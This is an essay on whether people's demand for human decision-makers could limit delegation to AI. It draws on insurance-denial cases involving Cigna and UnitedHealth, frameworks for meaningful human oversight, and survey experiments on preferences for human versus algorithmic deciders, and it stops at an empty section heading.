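# Legitimacy demand as a brake on delegating decisions to advanced AI

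## The claim and the terms it needs

Legitimacy demand is people's wish for a human to make a decision, or at least answer for it, before they accept it as rightful. People express it about parole, medical treatment, loans and insurance claims, which software now helps decide. One hope about advanced AI is that if enough people insist on a human, companies and governments may have to keep humans where they can stop the AI's decisions, even when using the AI alone would be cheaper. But this demand can put humans in two very different roles, as American health insurance shows.

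In many American states, an insurer may not refuse a claim on medical grounds until one of its own doctors has reviewed it. Regulators told ProPublica, which investigated the insurer Cigna with The Capitol Forum in 2023, that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use medical expertise to approve or deny the claim. A doctor who does this can refuse to sign the denial. Cigna handled some claims differently, according to internal documents and former employees. A system called PXDX compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests the company accepted for that diagnosis, and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

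Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system exists to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to describe doctors as denying claims without examining them. The dispute is now in a federal court in California, where patients asked in October 2026 for permission to sue on behalf of 3 million members, as Hoff reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).

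Both doctors work at a *human checkpoint*, a point in a process where a person must act before a decision takes effect. Each signs a letter, and the patient who receives it cannot tell which of them sent it.

### Legitimacy as an attitude

Social scientists use "legitimacy" for an attitude people hold toward an authority. *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022) starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition, the public's willingness to accept an authority's actions as valid. Mark Suchman defined it more broadly, as a general perception that an actor's conduct is proper under a society's shared norms. Tom Tyler, who studied why people obey the law, defined it more narrowly, as a felt obligation to comply regardless of personal gain.

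Here, *perceived legitimacy* means people's willingness to accept a decision as proper, which a survey can measure. A decision can have it without being correct, lawful or fair. Waldman and Martin had people rate short descriptions of government decisions, such as who gets parole and which potholes a city repairs. Putting a human in the loop raised the perceived legitimacy of an algorithm's decisions even when those decisions were likely to contain significant errors.

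It can be hard to infer people's attitudes from their behaviour. Nick van Terheyden, a physician and Cigna patient, received a denial for a $350 vitamin D test, bearing a medical director's signature. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. Not appealing doesn't show that a patient found the denial legitimate, since former employees told ProPublica that many patients pay to avoid the trouble of an appeal.

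The distinction matters because legitimacy demand works through people's attitudes. Public pressure on an insurer eases when people feel satisfied, which may happen well before its decisions improve.

### Five conditions for a meaningful checkpoint

A *meaningful checkpoint* is one where the human has the information, time, skill, authority and incentive to change the outcome. Any one of these can be missing even when the other four are present.

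- Information: the reviewer sees the facts of the case and enough of the machine's grounds to judge its output. The doctors who signed PXDX denials saw no patient records.
- Time: in March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in the first recorded death of that kind. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and warned the human operator 0.2 seconds before, which is about the length of a human reaction. (The operator was allegedly watching a phone. Liability fell on her and not on Uber.)
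- Skill: the reviewer can recognise an error. When Notre-Dame caught fire in 2019, the employee watching the alarm system was on his third day in the job, and a guard climbed to the wrong attic.
- Authority: a refusal takes effect. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm.
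- Incentive: the reviewer does not suffer for a justified refusal. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PXDX cases.

The Uber and Notre-Dame cases come from *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), which also summarises an earlier list by Sarah Sterz and others. On that list, effective oversight requires an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on one's own judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. The two lists overlap heavily. The main difference is that Sterz's list requires good intentions in the overseer, whereas "incentive" also covers how the employer treats an overseer who acts on them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds available time and resources, which are for the organisation to arrange. It also warns of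 an "illusion of human control" when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

That illusion is close to what "nominal" means here. A *nominal checkpoint* lacks one or more of the five conditions, so its human is present and formally responsible but could not change the outcome, or almost never would. Time and skill come in degrees, so many checkpoints in practice will fall between the two definitions. If the reporting is right, the Cigna doctors were a clear case of a nominal checkpoint.

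### Three grades of involvement

The five conditions describe the person's situation, while Chiodo and colleagues describe the design of the process, using a tool from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. They model a decision process as a program that pauses at certain points for an answer from an "oracle", an outside source whose answers the program's developer cannot predict. The human is the oracle. Designs differ in their number of *real queries*. A pause is a real query only if different answers leave different sets of results possible. The human may also call an emergency stop, but that power alone does not make a query real.

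This gives three grades, illustrated here with a route planner. In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries, and the driver takes or leaves the one route the program computes. In *endpoint action* there is exactly one query, at the end, and the human's answer is the result, as when the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one. In *involved interaction* there is more than one query, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver says they want to visit a sibling, and the planner asks about the date, the luggage and the other passengers, with each question depending on earlier answers. It may end by suggesting a train. A fixed questionnaire barely reaches this grade, because twenty yes-or-no questions, for example, are mathematically close to a single choice among 2^20 options (about a million), though no driver could read a menu that long.

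A process can involve humans more on paper than in practice. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, sold scores to banks, which then decided whether to lend. On paper, this appears to be endpoint action, but the Court of Justice of the European Union found in 2023 that lenders relied on the scores so heavily that SCHUFA's scoring was itself an automated decision. Chiodo and colleagues interpret this as a slip back into trivial monitoring, because a bank that accepts everyone above a threshold and rejects everyone below it does nothing that a line of code could not do. They propose involved interaction as the remedy, arguing that a lender who has to answer substantive questions throughout the process cannot approve the result without thinking about it.

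That seems too hopeful as a general rule, and they supply most of the reasons themselves. A developer can fill a process with pointless questions, or write a program that ignores the answers, and a large number of exchanges can hide that none of them mattered. Involved interaction also has a drawback for legitimacy demand, because the more often human and machine hand work back and forth, the harder it becomes to trace a bad result to anyone's choice. The design that gives the human the most influence may therefore do less to satisfy people who want somebody to answer for a decision.

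A trivial monitor can also be a meaningful checkpoint. Chiodo and colleagues accept that the power to halt a process is a crucial safety role. For a patient facing a denial, that power may be nearly all that matters, provided that the claim is paid when the doctor refuses to sign. If the unsigned denial passes to the next doctor, the refusal has achieved nothing. So whether a checkpoint is meaningful depends on what follows a refusal as well as on the monitor's grade.

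### Two hard cases

Suppose a reviewer agrees with the machine 99 times in 100. Her *override rate*, the share of machine recommendations that she changes, is 1%, which looks like rubber-stamping. But perhaps the machine is right 99 times in 100 and she catches the one mistake. What one wants to know is the share of the machine's errors that she catches:

share of errors caught = (override rate × share of overrides that are correct) ÷ machine's error rate

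Suppose a reviewer agrees with the machine on 99% of files, and all her overrides are correct. If the machine errs in 1% of cases, she catches every error. If it errs in 10% of cases, she catches one in ten. A colleague who reviews the more accurate machine's decisions and overrides one file in a hundred at random also agrees 99% of the time, but catches only about one error in a hundred.

A reviewer who agrees with the machine because it is right is therefore a meaningful checkpoint, as long as she would act differently if it were wrong. Her employer could test this by adding files with known errors to her queue, or by giving the same files to a second reviewer who does not see the machine's answer. A very low override rate is still a reason to investigate, but it cannot define whether a checkpoint is meaningful.

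The same reasoning weakens the best defence of PXDX. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built it, told ProPublica that the system merely identified claims the company had a right to deny. He may be right about most of them, but the checkpoint would still be nominal, because a doctor with no file and 1.2 seconds could not have found exceptions such as van Terheyden's.

The other hard case is a reviewer who may refuse but is punished for it. Patients' families claim in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth that its subsidiary naviHealth ran nursing-home coverage this way, using an algorithm called nH Predict that projects how long a patient will need to stay. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that managers set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. The news outlet STAT had already reported the target and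 the threat of dismissal, according to its entry for the Online Journalism Awards. In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), the plaintiffs add that the company's contracts leave decisions about medical necessity to physicians, but its staff are not free to depart from the algorithm. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict for coverage determinations and that the suit has no merit.

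Nobody has yet established who is right. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota deferred the question of whether nH Predict made coverage determinations until later in the case. It ordered the company to hand over documents dating back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute care recommendations. These documents could help answer that question. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the allegation, but is not enough by itself to establish whether doctors or software made the decisions.

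If the allegations are true, the checkpoint was nominal. The physicians had authority in the contract and would have lost their jobs for using it. Some might have refused anyway, but a safeguard that works only when an employee will accept dismissal is not going to work often. Milder pressure is harder to classify. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), notes that operators may decline to override a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if its recommendation later turns out to be correct. No manager needs to threaten anyone for that to happen. (An employer who paid a bonus for every override would break the incentive condition too, since the reviewer needs a reason to be right and not a reason to refuse.)

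### The claim as a chain

The claim that legitimacy demand will act as a brake on delegating decisions to AI has five links.

1. The demand exists and lasts. People want a human to decide, and go on wanting it as machines improve and become familiar.
2. It reaches the decisions that matter. Insurers maintain that AI never denies care, but as Stacie Sutter, an executive at a company that handles billing and claims for medical providers, told TechTarget for *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* (2026), the software determines which requests a clinician looks at in the first place. A patient who demands a human for the denial may never think to demand one for the sorting.
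3. It becomes a requirement: a law, a regulator's rule or a contract. The surviving claims against UnitedHealth rest on its own coverage documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.
4. The requirement yields a person able to stop the decision. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, is testing AI-assisted reviews in six states. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes the dispute over them: the agency in charge says that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation for non-payment, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, alleges inappropriately high denial rates and has sued for the records. The rule exists, and outsiders cannot yet see what it produces.
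5. Such people help keep advanced AI under human control. A capable claims reviewer protects patients, and it takes a further argument to get from there to control over AI systems much more powerful than an insurer's software.

The chain fails if any link does, so the whole can be in doubt even when each link looks fairly solid. To illustrate, if each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about one time in three. A link can also hold for one kind of decision and fail for another, so the demand might protect parole hearings but not credit scoring. And a company may keep a capable reviewer for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits, in which case the public's wish is not the reason the reviewer stays.

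The claim matters to AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm. Some of them worry about *gradual disempowerment*, the loss of human influence over society through many small handovers to AI rather than a sudden takeover. An insurer that replaces a claims reviewer with AI makes one such handover. Hardly anyone would oppose it as a danger to humanity, but patients might oppose it because they want a doctor to decide, even if they have no view about AI risk.

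## How much people will give up to have a human decide

A patient can tell a pollster that she wants a doctor to decide her claim without giving anything up. She might answer differently if the doctor took a month longer than the software or made twice as many mistakes. Companies that keep human deciders will also pass some of the cost on to their customers. The strength of legitimacy demand therefore depends on what people choose when a human decision is slower, less accurate or more expensive.

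Researchers measure this with a *conjoint experiment*, a survey in which people repeatedly choose between two options whose features vary at random. For example, one pair of hiring systems might include one with a human decider and many errors and one with no human and few errors, and the next pair might reverse this. Because each feature varies independently, systems with and without a human have, on average, the same error rates and other features. Researchers then compare how often people choose each kind. If people choose systems with a human 60% of the time and systems without one 32% of the time, having a human raises the chance that a system is chosen by 28 percentage points, or 0.28.

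The same data show how much people value a lower error rate. If cutting the rate from 30% to 10% is also worth 0.28 to them, an employer could remove the human, make that cut, and expect its system to be about as popular as before.

### What job seekers chose

Most conjoint research on human and algorithmic deciders has asked people to judge decisions about somebody else. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would prefer to be evaluated by. Each person made eight choices. The AI either decided alone, screened applicants so that a human could decide among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. The systems wrongly rejected about 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. They also varied in whether they offered an explanation, a human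 evaluation from the outset (an opt-out), a human re-review after a rejection (an appeal), and an independent audit for bias.

Involving a human, in either of the two ways, raised the probability that respondents chose a system by 27.2 percentage points. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points. The difference between the two effects is within the margin of error. Among 1,000 qualified applicants, the worse system would wrongly reject 300 and the better one 100. Adding a human to the worse system would make up for most of the choices it loses because of those 200 extra mistakes.

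The other features had smaller effects. An appeal added 0.156, the opt-out 0.129, an explanation 0.128 and the bias audit 0.068. The audit probably came last because it looks for unequal treatment across whole groups and gives a rejected applicant nothing to use.

Wang and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as an exchange rate. An average effect mixes how many people want a feature with how strongly they want it, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones.

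Respondents drew surprisingly little distinction between the two human roles. A human who decided after hearing the AI's suggestions added 0.287, and a human who decided only among the applicants the AI had passed added 0.257. In the screening design, an applicant whom the AI turns down never reaches a human at all. So a system in which nobody reads those applications earned nearly nine tenths of the credit that respondents gave to one in which a person can read them all. The preference for the fuller role didn't grow when the AI made more mistakes, either. (Whether a purely formal human satisfies people is a separate matter, with its own experiments.)

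### Is the human there to catch mistakes?

People might want a human to decide because humans catch errors, in which case the demand should fade as machines become more accurate. Or they might want a human because it shows that somebody looked at them and treated them as a person. Psychologists who study fair procedure have some evidence for the second reason, since people judge a process fairer when they get to speak, even if they speak too late to change the decision.

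The two views predict different things when errors become more common, most clearly for appeals. A qualified applicant is three times as likely to need an appeal if the system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants rather than 10%. If people value appeals only for the mistakes they reverse, they should value them much more in the worse system.

Wang and colleagues used an *equivalence test* to check whether a value stayed the same. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because a non-significant result may only mean that the sample was too small to reveal a change. Before looking at the data, the researchers set 0.05 in either direction as the largest change they would count as negligible. They called the value steady only if the whole 90% confidence interval, the range of changes compatible with the data, fell within that bound.

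| Feature | Added to probability of choice | Change in that effect as errors rose from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval | Within ±0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | 0.272 | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 | No |
| Appeal | 0.156 | +0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 | Yes |
| Opt-out | 0.129 | +0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 | Yes |
| Explanation | 0.128 | +0.010 | −0.011 to 0.030 | Yes |
| Bias audit | 0.068 | +0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 | Yes |

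People valued an appeal as much in the accurate system as in the inaccurate one, which is hard to explain if they value appeals only as a way to fix mistakes.

The value respondents placed on human involvement was 0.285 when the system wrongly rejected 10%, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. The error-catching view predicts that this value rises with the error rate, but the researchers found no sign of an increase. The drop at 30% is statistically significant in one model but not in another, and they draw no conclusion from it. They also can't claim that the value is constant.

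There is another reason, independent of the equivalence test, to doubt that respondents wanted the human for accuracy. The error rate on the screen was for the whole hiring system, including any errors the human caught. If respondents read it literally, those who preferred the human at the same stated error rate wanted something other than fewer errors. But they may not have read it literally. Some may have assumed that a human would understand their own unusual career, however the system treated other people.

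The appeal result is also open to other explanations. Wang and colleagues point out that applicants may trust an appeal less when the system around it makes more mistakes, which would cancel out their greater need for it. Applicants may also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the employer's system is more accurate than stated. The experiment is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that people want appeals to catch errors, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the demand comes from dignity, distrust or something else.

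### People who expect the human to do better

The result of Bansak and Paulson's *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (2024) fits the error-catching view better. About 9,000 Americans, this time as observers, read about decisions on either which defendants to release before trial or who gets a bank loan. Each chose ten times between two deciders. The profiles gave the rate of crimes by defendants the decider had mistakenly released (or of defaults on its loans), and the shares of white and minority people it had wrongly held in jail or refused a loan.

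In one group, respondents always had to choose between a human and an algorithm. Performance figures for both were drawn from the same distributions, so neither had an advantage on average. Respondents still chose the human about 54% of the time for pretrial release and 52% for loans, leads of 7.6 and 4.3 percentage points over the algorithm.

These small leads are averages over respondents who disagreed. The researchers asked which type of decider was fairer, and which more effective, in the real world. For pretrial release, 40% named humans on both counts and 33% named algorithms. For loans, 30% named humans and 38% named algorithms. The rest gave mixed answers. Respondents who favored humans chose the human 63% of the time in the release scenario and 59% in the loan scenario. Those who favored algorithms chose the algorithm 56% and 54% of the time. The human still led on loans, where more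 people favored algorithms, partly because those who favored humans chose in line with their view more consistently.

In this study, the wish for a human to decide looks a lot like an expectation that humans decide better. If so, evidence could change it. But the belief might also follow from the wish, since people who dislike the idea of a machine judge may for that reason tell a researcher that machines judge badly. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, and it shows only that the wish and the belief are correlated.

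An algorithm could also overcome the human's lead with modestly better outcomes. In the release scenario, it matched the human if its decisions led to a crime rate about 8 points lower. For loans, the study's regression figures imply that a default rate roughly one point lower would be enough.

This preference is much weaker than the one among job seekers, and two differences between the studies may explain why. Job seekers were choosing who would judge them, while Bansak and Paulson's respondents were choosing who would judge strangers. Bansak and Paulson's respondents also had to choose between a human and a machine, whereas job seekers who picked the human got one who worked alongside an AI.

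### How accuracy can look more or less important

Patients seem to put accuracy first. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,000 American adults, who compared pairs of imaginary visits for a rash (Wighton, 2026, *Medical AI*). Respondents were more likely to trust and choose the AI when it performed better, when regulators had approved it and when a clinician was present. Accuracy outweighed every other feature, while a clinician's presence raised the likelihood of choosing a visit by 18.4% (MacKenzie, 2026, *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI*). Trust rose by 32.5% when the AI performed at least as well as a medical professional, according to MLO's *Factors influencing public confidence in AI-driven healthcare*.

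How much accuracy seems to matter in a conjoint experiment depends on the range of accuracy the researcher shows, so these results don't establish that patients care more about accuracy than job seekers do. In the hiring study, each percentage point of wrongful rejections was worth about 0.014. Had the researchers compared error rates of 12% and 10%, human involvement would have looked nine or ten times as important as accuracy. A company choosing between two good AI systems often faces a gap that small, and when it does, removing human involvement may hurt it more than a slightly better model helps.

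*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* reports another survey experiment on a medical AI device, which measured both trust in the device and willingness to use it. Telling people that a health professional oversaw the device multiplied the odds that they would intend to use it by 1.47, enough to turn an even chance into about 60%. High performance multiplied the odds by 1.59 and regulatory approval by 1.73. Oversight also made people less likely to want a second opinion. But only high performance and expert endorsement measurably raised trust in the device's results. People apparently saw the professional's oversight as a reason to use the device, even though they trusted it no more than before.

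### When the human costs more

In all these experiments, people gave up nothing by choosing a human. In Bambauer and Risch's *Worse Than Human?*, that choice could mean giving something up, though only hypothetically. The survey collected 3,971 usable responses from Americans who imagined applying for a loan, contesting a traffic ticket, seeking a place in a clinical trial or hoping to win a coffee-shop gift card. It randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm as the decision-maker, described how the two compared, and offered the chance to switch.

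When respondents didn't know either decider's error rate and everything else was equal, 65% chose the human. When the algorithm was faster or cheaper and error rates were still unknown, 65% chose the algorithm. Even when respondents learned that the human rarely erred and the algorithm often did, 17% chose the algorithm at equal prices, and 34% chose it when it offered a better deal.

Overall, 52.2% chose the algorithm, which Bambauer and Risch present as a challenge to legal scholars who assume that people always want a human. That figure depends heavily on the study's design. The algorithm was sometimes faster and sometimes cheaper, but never slower or more expensive, so it had at least one advantage in about three quarters of the cases. When it had neither, only 38% chose it. That share rose to 47% when the algorithm was only faster, 57% when it was only cheaper, and 66% when it was both.

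The price gaps were also large. In the traffic case, a losing driver would pay $300 if the human decided and $200 if the algorithm did, and the gift card was worth $5 with a human instead of $15. Nearly two in five respondents still kept or chose the human when it cost them more, which is a minority but enough customers that a company would notice losing them.

The starting point also mattered. When the algorithm had the better price, 71% of people who began with it ended up with it, compared with 51% of those who began with a human. An employer that makes AI the default and offers a human on request will therefore get fewer requests than its applicants' preferences would suggest. Bambauer and Risch limited their claims to everyday decisions and excluded criminal sentencing, where people may be less willing to trade away a human decision. Their respondents leaned further towards the human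 when the decision was a traffic fine or a place in a clinical trial than when it was a gift card.

### What people do when the choice is real

All of these were choices on a screen, but the experiment in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) put real money at stake. Participants did a series of tasks and voted on whether a human or an algorithm could then redistribute the earnings between two of them. Over 60% of the more than 200 participants chose the algorithm, according to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions*. The researchers had wondered whether people would choose it to avoid a biased human, but that was not the reason.

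Afterwards, however, participants rated the human's decisions as fairer and more satisfying than the algorithm's. According to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022), they would accept a split that followed some recognisable principle of fairness, even if it wasn't their own, but reacted strongly against splits that followed none. People can evidently choose a decider in advance and still object to its decisions, so a company whose customers voted to let its AI decide could still face complaints about the results.

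Wang and colleagues asked job seekers whether an employer has the right to decide by AI, and whether they would apply to one that did. On a five-point scale, belief in the employer's right averaged 2.85 and intention to apply averaged 3.24. The two answers were positively correlated, and only 7.8% of the sample, about 150 people, doubted the employer's right but meant to apply anyway. The researchers caution that each average rests on a single question and that the two questions measure different things. Still, they conclude that the number of applications an employer receives is a poor guide to whether applicants accept its methods.

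People are also less free to leave than their stated intentions suggest. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey that Wang and colleagues cite, about two thirds of Americans would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help decide whom to hire. But three quarters of the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' own study said that AI had already evaluated them. Someone who needs work can't avoid every such employer, and the study had no option to turn down both systems. If people keep applying whatever they think of the change, an employer loses little by removing the human.

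There is little evidence that people act on the preference. None of these experiments had participants spend their own money to get a human decider. Bambauer and Risch considered doing so but decided against it, since a participant would get no real benefit from switching deciders. They did see some real behaviour by accident. They paid fifty cents per survey and rejected anyone who failed an attention check, and more than twenty of the rejected workers wrote in to ask for a human to override the software. A decision had just gone against these workers, and research on fair procedure suggests that procedure matters most to people with bad outcomes. A survey that asks people before they have had a bad outcome may therefore understate how much they would want a human afterwards.

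In 2020 Californians rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, after a campaign of roughly $10 million that called the algorithms discriminatory. The vote doesn't by itself show that people wanted a human to decide, because the alternative on the ballot was cash bail. It also fits poorly with Bansak and Paulson's finding that equal treatment across racial groups weighed least of all the performance measures when people chose between deciders, although about a quarter of respondents had named it as their top priority when asked directly. A referendum is closer to the direct question than to the choice, because voters don't have to pay extra for a human decider. A preference that many people would drop for a cheaper loan might therefore still win a vote.

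## Whether the preference for humans weakens as AI improves

The experiments so far measured people's preferences at one point in time. AI is improving quickly, and if the preference for humans weakens as it improves, that preference would stop slowing delegation just when advanced systems arrive.

How fast the preference for humans weakens should depend on the reasons behind it. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists several reasons why people prefer humans even to algorithms that outperform them. Some are beliefs about performance, such as that certain human experts know things no algorithm could, and these should weaken as AI improves. Others, such as a moral or emotional reaction against being judged by an algorithm, have little to do with accuracy and concern a person's standing, meaning her claim to be treated as someone the decider has to answer to. A defendant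 who wants a human judge because she thinks a person owes her a hearing has no reason to change her mind when the software's error rate halves.

Studies have found evidence for both kinds of reason. Job seekers valued an appeal equally whether the system made few errors or many, which fits a concern with standing. Bansak and Paulson's respondents chose humans more often if they thought humans decided better.

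### Telling people about the machine

Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, tested whether information changes the preference for humans. They asked nationally representative samples in six countries to choose between a human and an algorithm in ten scenarios, most of them involving a serious risk. Some respondents received no further information about either. Others read a brief account of the human's expertise, the data the algorithm relied on, or both.

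A strong majority preferred the human in every country. Pooled across countries, the description of the human's expertise increased that majority by three percentage points, and the description of the algorithm's data reduced it by eleven. Both together reduced it by eight, the sum of the separate effects. Perhaps people already assume that a human decider has expertise but know little about what an algorithm bases its decisions on. If so, part of the preference comes from ignorance, and a paragraph of text can reduce it.

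In Sunstein and Reisch's *Do People Like Algorithms?* (2023), information about the algorithm had what the researchers call a relatively modest effect on the preference for humans. But the descriptions covered what data the algorithm used, not how often it was right, so a long public record of good decisions might have a larger effect. Among people who reported good past experiences with algorithms, the description of the data was associated with a preference for the algorithm, though they may have had good experiences because they already liked algorithms. The initial preference for humans is also less firm than "a strong majority" suggests. In preliminary work for the paper, Sunstein and Reisch found people about equally divided when they knew nothing about either decider.

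Comparing AI with humans can shift opinion in AI's favour even when people learn nothing new. A team led by Florian Stoeckel, a political scientist at Exeter, asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they thought they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring if AI made the selection and if human recruiters did. Half answered about AI first and half about humans first. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people who had just considered AI worried more about bias in human recruiters, while people who had just considered human recruiters worried less about bias in AI.

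This shift is bad news for the brake, since AI is becoming the obvious alternative to almost any human official. In the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, Stoeckel warns that people can come to accept AI this way even when nobody has shown that the particular system is fair. It is unclear how long the shift lasts, because it came from the order of two questions in one survey. The researchers also measured fear of discrimination, and an applicant who thinks a human recruiter is more biased than software might still want to be interviewed by a human.

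### Working under an algorithm

Technologists often predict that people will get used to algorithms. A field experiment in early 2023 tested this over three waves with more than 1,500 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The workers first said whether they would support replacing humans with algorithms in various government decisions, such as granting parole and allocating food stamps. Days later, they learned that either an algorithm or a named member of staff had given them the $3 task they wanted or the $1 task they didn't. Both tasks involved the same work. Four to seven days after that, what appeared to be a different employer asked them about the policies again.

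Having an algorithmic boss made no measurable difference to the workers' policy views, whether it had treated them well or badly. But workers whom the algorithm assigned were less satisfied and put in less effort. One objected that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally". A worker whom a human had assigned made a similar complaint: "Danielle has no idea who I am or what I can do." Both wanted someone to have looked at them properly, which having a human boss doesn't guarantee.

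Reading expert comments about AI changed the workers' views. They were paid to rate short comments about either AI or fashion. Those who read mostly favourable comments about AI became more willing to see it used in policy, and those who read mostly unfavourable ones became less willing. For decisions about where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, the favourable comments raised support for AI by 12 percentage points, and the unfavourable ones lowered it by 8. The favourable comments also increased support among workers who had started out sceptical. When asked which comment had persuaded them most, 26% of those who read the favourable set chose one about AI's accuracy. Only 6% or 7% chose each of the comments about human moods and fatigue, so criticising human decision-makers may be a weaker argument than the Exeter result suggests.

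Information had little effect on views about parole and restraining orders, where support for AI was initially lowest. People may object in those cases because they think AI lacks the standing to decide, or they may only want stronger evidence before they trust a machine with someone's liberty. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

One small job also gives people little exposure to AI. Years of exposure might have a different effect, by changing what people regard as normal. The Conversation's *As the status quo shifts, we're becoming more forgiving* describes experiments in which psychologists told people that either humans or algorithms had traditionally done a task, and then showed them a mistake. When algorithms were the tradition, people forgave the algorithm's mistakes more readily and judged the same mistakes by humans more harshly. If living with a tradition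 has the same effect as being told about one, companies could weaken the demand for legitimacy just by deploying AI widely enough, whether or not the AI is any good.

The preference for humans hasn't weakened so far as AI has improved. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a survey, before and after chatbots became popular. Between the waves, as AI became more capable and more familiar, the share of answers calling a use of AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and average acceptance fell in five of the seven scenarios.

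### Giving reasons instead of a person

If people want someone to have considered their particular case, a letter that discusses it might satisfy them even if no human wrote it. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested this by showing 4,250 Germans three official decisions: an asylum seeker's request to move nearer his sister, a mother's application for a daycare place and a student's application for a master's course. Each letter either carried a human signature or stated that the decision was fully automated, and the researchers varied how much it explained. People rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment on a seven-point scale.

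The table gives the average ratings as differences from a human-signed letter with no explanation, worked out from the study's regression estimates.

| What the letter gave as its reason | Human-signed | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −0.58 |
| A mention of "the applicable regulations" | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| The general criteria | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| The specific cause, e.g. no free place at the daycare centres she chose | +0.82 | +0.64 |
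| What would have changed the result, e.g. choosing centres further away | +0.74 | +0.53 |

People rated the human letter higher in every row, but its lead shrank to about 0.2 points when both letters gave individual reasons. An automated letter with individual reasons scored well above a human letter that gave no reasons or only general criteria. An agency that wanted fewer complaints would apparently gain more by explaining its decisions than by adding a human signature, and most by doing both.

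The researchers say that individual reasons effectively closed the gap in two of the three scenarios. This is well supported for university admissions, where the difference was less than 0.1. In the asylum scenario, a gap of around 0.2 remained, though it was not statistically significant. The daycare gap narrowed but remained significant.

The letters were also about other people, and the researchers had written the reasons in them. A complex model may not be able to produce an accurate account of what caused its decision, but an agency could still send out a plausible explanation. Even people whose legitimacy demand is grounded in standing may accept a substitute, so an official under pressure to keep a human could offer better letters instead.

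### When good service makes people uneasy

The demand could also grow as AI succeeds. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, call this "failure by success": governments adopt AI because it works, and citizens later realise what they have given up. They tested the idea on 1,198 people in Britain, who read descriptions of tax administration, welfare claims and risk assessment for bail. In some descriptions, humans did the work. In others, AI did the routine part, and the text described its benefits. The rest added one of three risks to the description of AI and its benefits: that the state would come to depend on AI and lose its own expertise, that people couldn't effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

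Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also increased people's sense that they were losing control over government decisions by 0.36 points. When a description included a risk, trust fell below its level under human administration, and the sense of lost control rose to about 5.4, compared with 4.14 under human administration. Between 66% and 70% of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

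The measure itself probably produced some of the rise in trust, since one of its two questions asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions" and the AI description promised efficiency. The feeling of lost control is harder to dismiss because it appeared even when people had read only good news. People can evidently think that the tax office works better than it used to and still dislike having less say over it.

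Telling people about the risks caused the larger drop, but the public won't necessarily learn of those risks otherwise. Dependence on AI builds up slowly inside agencies, where few citizens can see it happen. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, people's views of AI in government also followed what they read, so the demand for legitimacy may depend less on how AI performs than on whether people hear from companies advertising its accuracy or from campaigners explaining what happens when nobody can overrule it.

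### Driverless taxis

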